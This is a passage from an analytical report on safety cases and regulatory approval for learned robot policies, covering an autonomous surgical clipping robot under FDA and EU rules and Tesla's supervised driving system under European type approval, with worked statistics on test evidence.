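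If the team can show that the monitor misses no more than 10% of errors and that the policy's own error rate is below 2%, the combined failure rate is below 0.2% even if the surgeon misses every error the monitor misses. The argument then no longer relies on the surgeon. Showing that the policy's error rate is below 2% takes about 150 organs without a hazardous failure, which is realistic. Because this evidence comes from organs on a bench, it would support moving to living animals or a closely supervised first trial, but not routine use in patients.

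The hospital must also screen patients to keep the robot within the narrower domain. If 1 patient in 10 has a crossed artery, screening would have to miss fewer than about 1 in 100 of these patients to keep them below 0.1% of those the robot treats. To show this with 95% confidence, the hospital would need to screen about 3,000 patients, about 300 of them with crossed arteries, and miss none of the 300. It can collect this evidence from ordinary operations before the robot treats anyone.

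Screening must continue while the robot works, because bleeding can begin or the camera can move. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to check throughout use that the main assumptions still hold. In their example, a car with a pedestrian detector meant for daylight measures the light level and hands control to the driver when it gets too dark. "Ordinary anatomy" is harder to measure than light, so the clipping team would have to define it in terms that a surgeon or a program can check, such as two separate tubes that are both visible along their full length. A driving company has a similar difficulty with "ordinary junctions" in a new city, because its maps can confirm which street the car is on but not whether local drivers behave as the policy assumes. A driverless car also has no driver to take over when a check fails.

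Engineers can add a check based on the policy itself. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, argue that a robot should sometimes not run its policy, even if it then completes fewer tasks. They identify a region of states from which the policy should succeed despite small changes, and use a recovery policy to improve performance. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) learns a score for each combination of state and action, and treats scores of at least zero as safe. If the robot leaves the safe region, a filter can steer it back towards it.

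These methods could detect that the clip applier has drifted to a position from which the policy cannot recover. But both measure safety largely by whether the policy will complete its task, so a successful run that bruises the tissue could still count as safe. The safe region in *TAIL-Safe* is also only as accurate as the learned score, which could be wrong for unfamiliar anatomy.

### After retraining

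Suppose the team adds 60 demonstrations from inflamed gallbladders and retrains the policy. AMLAS requires developers to repeat its deployment process for every update, and ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on retraining, revalidation and reapproval. Regulatory provisions include predetermined change control plans for medical devices and software-update rules for vehicles.

The team can keep some of its evidence, depending on whether each piece was about the old policy or something else.

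| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| List of hazards | Keep, but check whether the new policy creates others |
| Accuracy of screening for crossed arteries | Keep while the patients and the screening method stay the same |
| Time the robot takes to stop | Keep if the hardware and control software have not changed |
| 60 closed-loop trials | Repeat on new organs |
| Monitor's threshold and miss rate | Measure again with the new policy |
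| Safety filter's allowance for errors | Recalibrate |
| Surgeon's miss rate | Measure again if the robot moves or fails differently |

The old trials still give some reason to expect the new policy to do well, particularly if the change was small, but the 4.9% limit does not apply to the new policy.

An update can make a robot's policy safer on average and still introduce a dangerous failure. In a hypothetical example, new demonstrations teach a surgical robot to pull harder, which helps with inflamed tissue but tears fragile tissue.

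| Tissue | Share of patients | Hazardous errors, old policy | Hazardous errors, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Inflamed | 15% | 6% | 2% |
| Fragile | 5% | 1% | 8% |
| Average | | 1.75% | 1.02% |

The average risk falls by about 40%, but patients with fragile tissue face eight times the risk. A new test on 60 randomly chosen organs would have a 79% chance of showing no failure on fragile tissue, mostly because it would include only about three such organs. A test on 60 fragile organs would almost certainly show at least one failure.

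Teams can therefore keep a permanent set of difficult cases and test every version of the policy on it, as long as they never train on it. Driving developers can do this in simulation. They need to include cities where the policy already worked, because training on recordings from a new city can change its behaviour everywhere. A surgical team would have to rely mainly on artificial tissue.

### Arguing towards a chosen conclusion

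The main criticism of safety cases is that developers usually know which conclusion they want before they start, so they can collect evidence for it and choose assumptions that make the argument work. The clipping team could multiply 4.9%, 10% and 20%, each backed by a test or a stated assumption, and report a risk of 0.1% without mentioning that they had assumed independence.

UL 4600 leaves developers a lot of discretion. UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that the standard sets neither pass-or-fail criteria for safety nor an acceptable level of risk. This discretion matters more if the law comes to rely on safety cases. According to UL Standards & Engagement, a proposed US law, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require manufacturers of automated commercial trucks to produce a safety case.

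Independent review is the usual answer to this problem, but its value depends on what the reviewer does. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, unofficial answers by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor must be independent but may work for the developer, and that the developer doesn't have to publish the safety case. The assessor mainly checks that the safety case is complete and that its claims can be traced to evidence, while members of the development team can assess the technical content. An assessor could therefore trace the clipping team's three numbers to their sources without questioning whether they should be multiplied. A reviewer with the expertise and authority to reject the argument would be a better safeguard.

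Another reply is to make developers search for counter-evidence and record what they find. For each claim, the team would write down what would disprove it, then ask people outside the development team to look for it. To test the claim that the monitor catches 90% of errors, they might stage errors in blood and smoke. Fixing the pass mark before testing also helps. GS and colleagues separate statistical confidence from the highest acceptable failure rate, which expresses how much risk people will tolerate. A team that sets the acceptable failure rate after seeing its results can always choose one it has met.

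Developers can also keep testing the argument once the system is in use. Fratrik and Nneji (2020) call traditional safety engineering necessary but not sufficient for autonomous systems, and want developers to collect measurements as well as evidence about their engineering process. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators for this. One preferred form, which UL reports the 2023 edition defined more precisely, ties a measurement and a threshold to a particular claim. For example, the clipping team might claim that fewer than 0.1% of the patients its robot treats have crossed arteries. If surgeons find crossed arteries in five of the first 1,000 operations, the team has strong evidence that the claim is false and should stop using the robot until it has fixed the screening.

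The number of errors that the monitor misses and the surgeon catches would be a poor indicator, for the same reason that intervention counts are. It would be zero if the monitor were perfect, but also if the surgeon missed every error that the monitor missed. To tell these cases apart, the hospital would need other surgeons to review a random sample of recordings.

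## What regulators require before a learned policy operates on patients

In the United States, the clipping team would need the FDA's permission as well as a convincing safety case before operating on patients. The FDA has not yet published guidance for surgical robots that act autonomously, so reviewers would have to apply rules written for other devices.

### One robot, several routes to market

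The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and Agler describes the main route for each. The manufacturer of a moderate-risk (Class II) device usually argues in a 510(k) submission that the device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. If no predicate exists, the manufacturer can make a De Novo request. The FDA then creates a new category with its own "special controls", such as required tests, and the device becomes a predicate for later ones. A high-risk (Class III) device needs premarket approval (PMA), for which the manufacturer must show that the device itself is safe and effective.

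MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* gives FDA review times of about 90 days for a 510(k), 150 for a De Novo request and 180 to 360 for a PMA. It lists a pivotal clinical trial among the PMA requirements.

The clipping robot could pass through all three routes as its developers add autonomy. The FDA has not ruled on such a device, so the routes in the table are only plausible readings of the rules.

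| Version of the robot | Who chooses the tube | Who moves the instrument | Plausible route | What the FDA would newly have to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surgical robot | Surgeon | Surgeon | 510(k) | Does it follow commands accurately? |
| Software outlines the duct on the screen | Surgeon, with advice | Surgeon | 510(k) or De Novo | Do surgeons follow wrong outlines? |
| Robot clips a tube the surgeon has marked | Surgeon | Policy | De Novo or PMA | Does the policy clip safely on unfamiliar anatomy? |
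| Robot chooses the tube and clips it | Policy | Policy | PMA, or De Novo with strict controls | Can the surgeon stop a wrong clip in time? |

The FDA's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015) places today's surgeon-controlled robots in Class II. Agler warns that adding autonomy may change a device's classification, and that it may then need premarket approval (PMA). This is because a device with new technology can qualify for a 510(k) only if it has the same intended use as its predicate and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The question for a surgeon-controlled robot is whether it follows the surgeon's hand accurately. If the robot chooses which tube to operate on, there is also the question of whether it chooses correctly, because it can follow its own commands perfectly and still injure the patient.

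Regulators can also move a type of device to a lower-risk class. The da Vinci started as a Class III device on the premarket approval (PMA) route, according to MedDeviceGuide, but the FDA later treated such robots as Class II.

If the FDA granted a De Novo request for the first learned clipping policy, a second company could file a 510(k) and argue that its policy is equivalent because it does the same task with the same kind of network. That would be a poor argument, because the same kind of network can do well in one study and badly in another. The special controls would therefore have to require closed-loop tests of each new policy on new anatomy, instead of a comparison with the old one. The FDA has used special controls for surgical robots before. According to the agenda of a 2024 session with regulators, published by the Society of Robotic Surgery (SRS, 2024), recent De Novo decisions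 required training programmes for surgeons, and one introduced a "premarket clinical performance validation test".

### Functions the FDA has already cleared

Agler gives two examples of cleared surgical products that use machine learning to track instruments in the endoscope image. Moon Surgical's Maestro moves the camera by itself to keep a chosen instrument centred. A function of Covidien's Touch Surgery Aide only marks the edge of the screen where an instrument left the view. Both have 510(k) numbers, so their manufacturers had to show equivalence to an existing device, which is a much narrower claim than a low injury rate in patients.

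Neither function cuts or clips anything. If Maestro follows the wrong instrument, the surgeon loses the view and can stop operating until it returns. But an automatic camera could make a learned policy trained at one endoscope angle miss its target each time the camera moved. Separate clearances for the camera and the policy would not cover their use together.

AquaBeam, a robot that removes prostate tissue with a water jet, has stronger clinical evidence. The surgeon marks the area to remove on an ultrasound image, and the robot moves the jet by itself. The FDA granted its De Novo request in December 2017, after the WATER trial had randomly assigned 181 men to the robot or to standard surgery. Complications counted in the trial's main safety measure occurred in 26% of the robot's patients and 42% of those who had standard surgery. But AquaBeam follows a plan that the surgeon can inspect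 before the jet starts, whereas a learned policy chooses its movements during the operation, so the surgeon has no complete plan to approve beforehand.

### Draft guidance that stops short of autonomy

In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers of robotically assisted surgical devices should submit before marketing. According to *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026), the main topics of the 50-page document include stability and delay, control of instrument position, visualisation, software, wireless links, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training.

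The clipping team could use some of this evidence in its safety case. The delay between command and movement affects whether a surgeon can stop a wrong clip, and a safety filter needs accurate instrument positions. But these are mostly properties of the machine, so tests of them would give the same results whether the policy had learned from 12 organs or 1,200.

The draft does not cover autonomous robots or robots that a surgeon controls from outside the operating room. *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), from Medmarc, an insurer of device companies, adds that the FDA thinks some of the advice may be relevant to them anyway. Medmarc describes the devices in scope as teleoperated systems under a practitioner's "direct control or supervision". A surgeon would supervise the clipping robot but would not be teleoperating it while it clips, so it is not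 obvious whether the draft covers it. The team would be wise to ask the FDA before spending money on tests.

*Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that industry and patient groups have asked for narrower cybersecurity requirements, consistency with other FDA guidance, and answers to questions about animal testing and evaluation by simulation. Those answers will matter to developers of learned policies, who may hope to replace some animal tests with simulated ones. But a simulator good enough to test how accurately an instrument moves may be useless for testing a policy that acts on images of tissue, so acceptance of simulation for surgeon-controlled robots would settle little about its use in autonomous ones.

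The FDA held a separate workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots on 2 and 3 December 2026. The workshop notice, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), describes a forum for hearing from manufacturers, clinicians and patients about benefits and risks. Medmarc lists terminology, technical considerations and future policy among the planned topics. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems and that developments in several fields have accelerated their autonomous capabilities. The workshop was meant to gather views, so it set no new requirements for developers.

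Detailed rules may take a while. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA's top priorities for fiscal year 2027 include finalising its guidance on surgical robots and separate guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their lifetime. The only new draft among them concerns generative AI. Until there is guidance on autonomous surgery, a developer's best source of regulatory advice is a pre-submission, a formal request for feedback on a specific device. Agler says written feedback usually takes 70 days and recommends asking early, because a surprise about classification late in development can force an expensive redesign.

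### Could the FDA test a policy like a trainee doctor?

*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the FDA put out as a discussion paper on 18 August 2026, is neither draft nor final guidance and does not convey what evidence the agency will expect in future submissions. It may still influence later rules, and it addresses how to evaluate a system that will meet far more situations than anyone can test, a problem that learned surgical policies share.

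It is unclear whether a surgical policy would count as generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes these devices as able to accept open-ended inputs and produce variable outputs. ACT gives the same output for the same images, while a diffusion policy can give different ones, and a vision-language-action model also takes instructions in words. It would be odd to regulate clipping robots differently based on which of these three models they use, since they can all injure a patient in the same way.

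*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) grades risk on two axes, how autonomously the software acts and how much harm follows from relying on a wrong output. The four levels of autonomy are informing without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The clipping policy would be at the third level and rated severe for harm. Lenz compares these axes with ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which considers the probability and severity of harm. More autonomy raises the probability because, with less oversight, a wrong output is more likely to reach the patient.

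That reasoning works only as well as the supervision does. A robot that waits for the surgeon's confirmation before closing a clip and one that gives the surgeon half a second to react are both "supervised", but the surgeon will catch far more errors with the first. A surgical version of the grid would need to replace the level of supervision with the measured share of errors that supervisors stop. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from another law firm, also points out that nobody knows how the grid maps onto Classes I to III.

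The paper suggests gathering evidence through a competency assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. The first part is benchmarking, or standard tests away from patients. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, lists the ten elements of benchmarking in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Several would suit a surgical policy, including consistent behaviour over repeated runs, recognising uncertainty, performance in subgroups of patients, and human checkpoints before irreversible actions. Others, such as communicating clearly, are meant for conversational software. None of the ten covers force on tissue. Lenz also describes benchmarks as reusable tests, but a gallbladder can't be reused once the robot has clipped and cut its duct. A surgical benchmark would probably have to use recordings or simulations, each of which has weaknesses.

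The second part, clinical confirmation, has five possible forms in the paper. A clipping team might adapt them as follows.

| Form of confirmation | Version for the clipping policy | Do the policy's movements affect what it sees next? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run it on recorded operations | No |
| Shadow deployment | Run it silently during a surgeon's operation | No |
| Standardised patient interactions | Use prepared organs in place of trained actors | Yes, but outside a patient |
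| Clinician adjudication | Ask surgeons to judge recorded clip placements | Only if the policy made them |
| Prospective study | Operate on consenting patients under supervision | Yes |

The first two are open-loop tests, so they cannot show whether small errors compound or how hard the robot pulls. Shadow deployment could still show how often the policy picks the wrong tube on anatomy it has never seen, which is one of the most important questions and one that tests on pig organs are unlikely to answer. Just before the surgeon places each clip, the software would record which tube the policy would have chosen. This would pose no risk to patients, and 3,000 ordinary operations would include perhaps 300 on patients with crossed arteries.

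Yang et al. (2017), in *Medical robotics*, argued that a highly autonomous robot would be practising medicine as well as being a device, and that the FDA regulates only devices. They suggested that the FDA could certify the design while the "robotic surgeon" also needed a licence or certificate. However, a licensing examination samples only a small part of what a candidate will face. Examiners can assume that a trainee who clips 20 ducts correctly will not be confused by a missing surgical drape, but they cannot assume this of a learned policy, since all four suture-following policies did worse without a drape.

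### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a premarket study covers one version of the software in one population, can bankrupt a small company, and misses failures that appear only in use. Innolitics sells services to such companies, but its point about new populations is fair. Lenz notes that the FDA's earlier guidance on benefit and risk allows this kind of trade, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it in practice.

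The trade makes more sense when a clinician can review an output before anyone acts on it. With a clipping robot, a failure would often be discovered only after it had injured a patient. If the manufacturer claimed an injury rate of 0.1% but the true rate was 0.5%, the first 1,000 operations would injure about five patients instead of one, and some of those injuries might not be found for months. Monitoring near misses and screening failures would give earlier warnings. But closed-loop tests on organs endanger nobody, so giving them up would still be hard to justify.

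### Retraining without a new application

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer agree on changes to a device with the FDA in advance. The plan describes the changes, the method for making and testing them, and their expected effect on benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer needs no new submission for updates that follow it. Covington dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them. According to a white paper by a society of endoscopic surgeons, SAGES (2025), the plans are needed because regulators designed the device classes for products whose functions stay fixed.

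Retraining on new demonstrations could fit such a plan in some cases, as long as the device keeps its intended use.

| Proposed update to the clipping policy | Would it fit a PCCP? |
|---|---|
| More demonstrations on ordinary anatomy, recorded in the same way | Probably, with a fixed closed-loop test on new organs |
| Corrections from surgeons' takeovers at several hospitals | Possibly, if the plan states how engineers select them |
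| Demonstrations on crossed arteries, so that the robot can treat these patients | Probably not, because it extends the device to new patients |
| A different pretrained network | Probably not, because the old tests say little about the new policy |
| Continuous learning on each hospital's robot | Hardly, because every robot would soon have its own untested policy |

The change in the first row is the easiest to approve but would do little for unfamiliar patients. Retraining could prevent the most injuries in the third row, but that change would probably need a new submission. This is frustrating for the developer, though a reviewer has good reason to look again when the robot would treat patients it was previously barred from treating.

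A plan must also limit how many times the manufacturer can attempt the test. If the plan requires a policy to operate on 150 new organs without a hazardous failure, a policy that fails hazardously on 2% of organs has about a 5% chance of passing. If a team trains ten policies with this failure rate and tests each on its own 150 organs, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%. Unless the plan requires the team to report all ten results, the FDA would see only the perfect record of a policy that passed.

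Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is considering a range of controls for changes to generative AI, from internal documentation to authorisation before release. Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) are one option. The FDA also wants to know how manufacturers would detect updates to a network that another company supplies. A surgical team can avoid unannounced updates by storing a fixed copy of the network on the robot. The team would still have to test more than the network, since the FDA expects manufacturers to evaluate the finished product, according to Covington.

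### The first patients

There is no sign yet that a policy learned by imitation has operated on a living person. Nordqvist (2026) reported in September that researchers had shown a robot completing a complex procedure on experimental tissue, but that surgeons still controlled operations in hospitals (*Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*). A general news article could easily miss a small trial, but this one agrees with the published tests of the bowel and appendix policies, which got no further than live animals. Human trials may be close. Medmarc reports that a US government agency will spend up to $175.3 million over five years on autonomous surgical robots, including ones that treat strokes from inside blood vessels.

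An American team needs an investigational device exemption (IDE) to try a policy on patients before getting permission to market it. If the device poses a significant risk, as a clipping robot surely would, both the FDA and a hospital's ethics board must approve the study, and each patient must consent. If the risk is in doubt, the FDA will issue a formal determination, within 90 days according to Agler. The exemption permits only research, not sale of the robot.

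A developer can begin with an early feasibility study, which allows design changes along the way and usually starts with fewer than ten patients. That is far too few patients to show that failures are rare, so the team mostly learns whether the robot works at all in a human body and whether the surgeon can supervise it.

The IDEAL framework, which surgeons and research methodologists developed for introducing new operations, suggests what should come next. Its letters stand for five stages. In the *idea* stage, surgeons try the innovation on one or a few patients. In *development*, a small number of surgeons refine it on tens of patients and report every change. In *exploration*, more surgeons use it on a larger group and agree on which patients it suits and how to measure success. In *assessment*, researchers compare it with standard treatment, ideally in a randomised trial, and in *long-term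 study* they follow patients through a registry to find rare or late harm. A later version for devices adds an initial stage of laboratory and animal work.

IDEAL is advice with no legal force, and its development stage fits a learned policy awkwardly because it encourages frequent improvements. If a team retrains the policy after every ten patients, its first 50 patients amount to five separate trials of ten. The team should freeze the policy before the exploration stage, or at the latest before the randomised trial. The team could also use the early stages to record unusual anatomy and shadow the surgeon on patients whom the robot is not yet allowed to treat.

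### How European law differs

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since May 2021. The manufacturer of a surgical robot applies to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. The MDR sorts devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. A rule that could matter a great deal to learned policies puts a therapeutic device in Class III if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient, with closed-loop systems as an example. If recognising the cystic duct counts as diagnosis, the clipping policy would be in this highest class, where the manufacturer normally has to carry out a clinical investigation. A lawyer could argue that finding the duct is navigation, not diagnosis, so the outcome is hard to predict.

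Nordqvist reports that the da Vinci 5 received European clearance for force feedback in 2026. The feature is meant for the surgeon, but a safety filter that limits force would need the same kind of measurement, so the clearance could indirectly help autonomous surgery.

The EU's AI Act adds further duties by treating AI in a medical device as high-risk whenever the device needs a notified body's assessment. This would include the clipping policy. Training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must take account of the geographical, contextual and functional setting in which the system will work. Demonstrations from only a few settings may not meet this requirement. A developer whose recordings left out every organ with a crossed artery would struggle to argue that they represent gallbladder patients in general, and would have to narrow the intended use or collect more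 data.

The Act also requires human oversight in proportion to the risk, the autonomy and the context of use, and people must be able to interrupt the system safely. The University of Verona's *Workshop at ICRA 2024* (2024) describes this as continuous supervision of surgical autonomy, with the ability to intervene and stop the system. For a robot clipping next to the bile duct, both readings probably require the same oversight, but neither specifies how many errors the surgeon has to catch.

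The AI Act treats changes planned before the first assessment similarly to those in a PCCP. When a system continues to learn in use, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider defined it in advance and included it in the technical documentation. The MDR also applies, so a significant change to the robot can still require the notified body's approval.

The AI Act's timetable has been less settled than the MDR's. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its original text applied the high-risk duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would apply to manufacturers only through medical-device law. A team that plans a European launch without designing for the stricter version risks having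 to collect its training data again.

International standards help manufacturers meet US and European rules. IEC 80601-2-77 covers the basic safety of robotically assisted surgical equipment, including mechanical and electrical hazards. IEC 62304 covers how developers write, test and maintain medical software, with stricter requirements where a failure could cause serious injury. It can help the clipping team show that the robot runs the policy the team tested, but not that the policy learned to clip the right tube. IEC 62366-1 covers errors in use, so a test of whether surgeons notice the robot heading for the wrong tube would naturally fall under it. None of the three standards sets a minimum number of patients, organs or demonstrations.

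## What regulators require before a learned policy drives on public roads

Learned driving policies, unlike surgical ones, are already in everyday public use. Tesla's customers in North America drove nearly 2 billion miles with one in 2025, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence the company prepared for European regulators. Regulators' requirements for such a policy depend mainly on whether a human is still responsible for the driving.

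### Assistance and automation

When a driver is responsible, the regulator must judge the policy and the driver together, so the evidence has to cover how the car keeps drivers attentive and how much time they have to react. A driverless car must handle everything in its operating domain, detect when it is about to leave that domain, and stop safely without help.

The maker largely decides whether a system counts as driver assistance or as driverless. A car that can cross a city by itself is still Level 2 if its maker requires the driver to supervise. A company with too little evidence for driverless use can therefore sell the same policy as driver assistance, which is reasonable only if drivers supervise it effectively.

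| Place | A driver is responsible | Nobody in the car is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Approval before sale under UN Regulation 171, or an exemption from it | Approval before sale under Regulation 2022/1426, and national rules on where the vehicle may operate |
| UK | Approval before sale | Authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force |
| US | The maker certifies its own vehicle | The maker certifies its own vehicle, and some states require permits |

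### How the EU approves a driverless vehicle

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers vehicles that drive themselves in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. It doesn't cover a private car that takes over driving on the motorway and hands back control at the exit, because a vehicle with both manual and automated modes may switch between them only at a standstill. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways.

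The developer first states the operating domain, including the places, times of day and weather in which the vehicle will drive. This helps developers with few local demonstrations, because they can limit the domain to one district and record every junction in it. They would need separate evidence for a second district.

The assessment then covers traffic scenarios. Nominal scenarios are ordinary situations, and failure scenarios involve a broken component. Critical scenarios include very rare events and difficult conditions, such as low sun shining into the cameras. A policy can pass all of them and still fail in a situation they don't include, so the regulation also requires an audit.

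For the audit, the maker must have a safety management system, meaning documented processes for finding and controlling hazards throughout the vehicle's life. It must also show that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, checks this argument and whether any simulations used to support it are credible. It also tests the vehicle on a track and on the road. Once the vehicle is in service, the maker must monitor its safety and report to the authority.

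The word "overall" allows averaging. A robotaxi that hit more pedestrians at night than human drivers do, but far fewer cars by day, could still meet the definition.

The regulation's annexes give one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative limit. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, by the zero-failure formula. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running ten hours a day would need five and a half years to accumulate those hours. No authority can confirm such a figure before approval, so the reliability of an approval depends heavily on how well the authority examines the manufacturer's safety argument.

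The EU also allows no more than 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type, which limits how many people a mistake could affect. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* took steps to lift this limit for automated valet parking, where cars move very slowly, and added technical requirements for it. The limit still applies to robotaxis.

### The two UN regulations

UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. It requires the car to monitor the driver and give escalating warnings, and it requires the manufacturer to report on safety in use. According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026), current law allows hands-off assistance on motorways, but similar systems elsewhere require the driver's hands on the wheel.

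A UN regulation for automated driving systems, which would cover driving without human supervision, is at an earlier stage. A UN working party approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to a vote planned for June. Much like the EU regulation, the draft combines a safety case, an audit of the maker, tests and in-service reporting. UN vehicle rules adopted in June normally take effect the following January, so no maker could hold an approval under this one in December 2026.

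### Britain's careful driver and America's recalls

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter benchmark than the EU, which compares automated vehicles with manually driven ones. The government must write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard excludes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If careful drivers injure people half as often as the average driver, supporting a claim about injuries would take 7.8 million miles instead of 3.9 million. But nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful drivers, so regulators will have to estimate the benchmark or judge individual manoeuvres, as a driving examiner does.

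Under the Act, the company that obtains the authorisation is responsible for how the car drives, and inspectors can investigate incidents to find causes without assigning blame. The government aims to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. For the interim, it planned a permit scheme for pilot driverless taxi and bus services, starting in spring 2026.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator checks compliance afterwards. None of these standards covers how well a learned policy drives. A developer needs no federal permission to operate in a new city, even if it has few recordings of driving there, although states such as California require permits for driverless services.

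NHTSA therefore relies heavily on evidence collected after vehicles are in use. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving supervised or driverless systems, though it relaxed the order in June 2025. It can also investigate defects and require a recall, which may be a software update sent to the car. These reports and investigations produce evidence about real drivers on real roads, but often only after people have been hurt, as in the Autopilot investigation.

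### Tesla's route through the Netherlands

Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is the best-documented European test of these rules. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it on 10 April 2026. RDW says it examined the system for more than a year and a half on its test track and on public roads.

Tesla's system does not fully comply with UN Regulation 171, so the company used a route for new technology in Article 39 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018). The maker must explain why its technology conflicts with the existing rules and present test results proving that it is at least as safe as those rules require. One country's authority can then grant a provisional approval, which is valid only in that country unless other member states accept it. Approval for the whole EU needs authorisation from the Commission, and member states vote on this in a committee.

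Tesla's explanation for the conflict is that its network learned by imitating good human driving. The network chooses a path through a probabilistic calculation, which Tesla considers incompatible with rules written for deterministic systems. The company asked for five exemptions. Two would let the car start manoeuvres by itself without asking for hands on the wheel, one on highways and the other on other roads. The remaining three would let the car:

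- start a manoeuvre even if it has just warned the driver about inattention
- corner harder than the rules allow
- sometimes exceed the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic.

The exemption for inattentive drivers is hard to reconcile with a system whose main safeguard is the driver. Tesla replies that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds after a driver-monitoring warning. That is still almost 13 million lane changes, and the figure comes from the monitoring system used there, not the European one.

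Tesla has changed the system since April. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that the company renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving, tightened driver monitoring and lowered the maximum speed a driver can set from 50% to 10% above the limit, or from 75 to 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that drivers must now also hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. According to a Commission letter that Jakobi describes, everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary before EU-wide approval.

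The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the committee had postponed its discussion of the system from November to 15 December. If a vote takes place, approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, one of the most vocal doubters, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. By then, twelve states had recognised the Dutch approval, but Germany had not.

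If the Commission formally refuses authorisation, the provisional approval ends six months later. A vote that falls short of the required majority might not start that six-month period.

### What Tesla's miles can prove

| Tesla's evidence | Result Tesla reports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in North America | 40–69% fewer major collisions than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features | Different roads and software |
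| Engineering cars in 8 European countries | No collisions due to the system in over 793,000 miles | Professional drivers and too few miles |
| Fixed routes in 6 European cities | No safety-critical events in over 230,000 tests | Only six cities |
| 708 European samples of driving above the detected limit | In 98% of high-speed cases, no faster than the median of surrounding traffic | Does not show that the speed was safe |

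The North American comparison covers the most miles, but Tesla acknowledges that it does not control for weather, time of day, congestion or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers may switch the system on when driving is easy. Tesla separates the results by type of road, but this removes only part of the problem.

The European mileage is too small for a precise estimate of the injury rate. Tesla had no collisions in 793,000 miles, which puts the 95% upper limit on its collision rate at about 3.8 per million miles. The rate used earlier for American human drivers was 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, so Tesla's result is compatible with an injury rate about five times as high. The collision count also excludes any error that the engineer at the wheel corrected in time.

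Like SRT-H's 136 surgical steps, the 230,000 tests are not independent. Each test is one encounter with something like a traffic light or a crossing, and many took place in the same city. If the six cities were a random sample, the upper limit on the share of European cities where the system would have a safety-critical event would be 39%. The routes did reveal smaller problems. The system passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, so it failed about 77, and each failure would be worth studying.

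Seven traffic-safety researchers examined Tesla's methods for Reuters, as reported in Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). They considered the European sample too small to compare crash rates. Tesla had instead used measures such as hard braking, honking and indicator use. The researchers considered hard braking a better proxy for danger than honking or indicator use, but said its relation to crashes was not well established. They found no evidence in Tesla's study that Full Self-Driving prevents fatal crashes.

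### Evidence the public cannot check

RDW says it did not rely on Tesla's statistics. Its own tests could therefore be much stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot judge them. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reports that RDW will not explain how it evaluated the system or why it concluded it was safe, because this would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets. Emails show that Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024.

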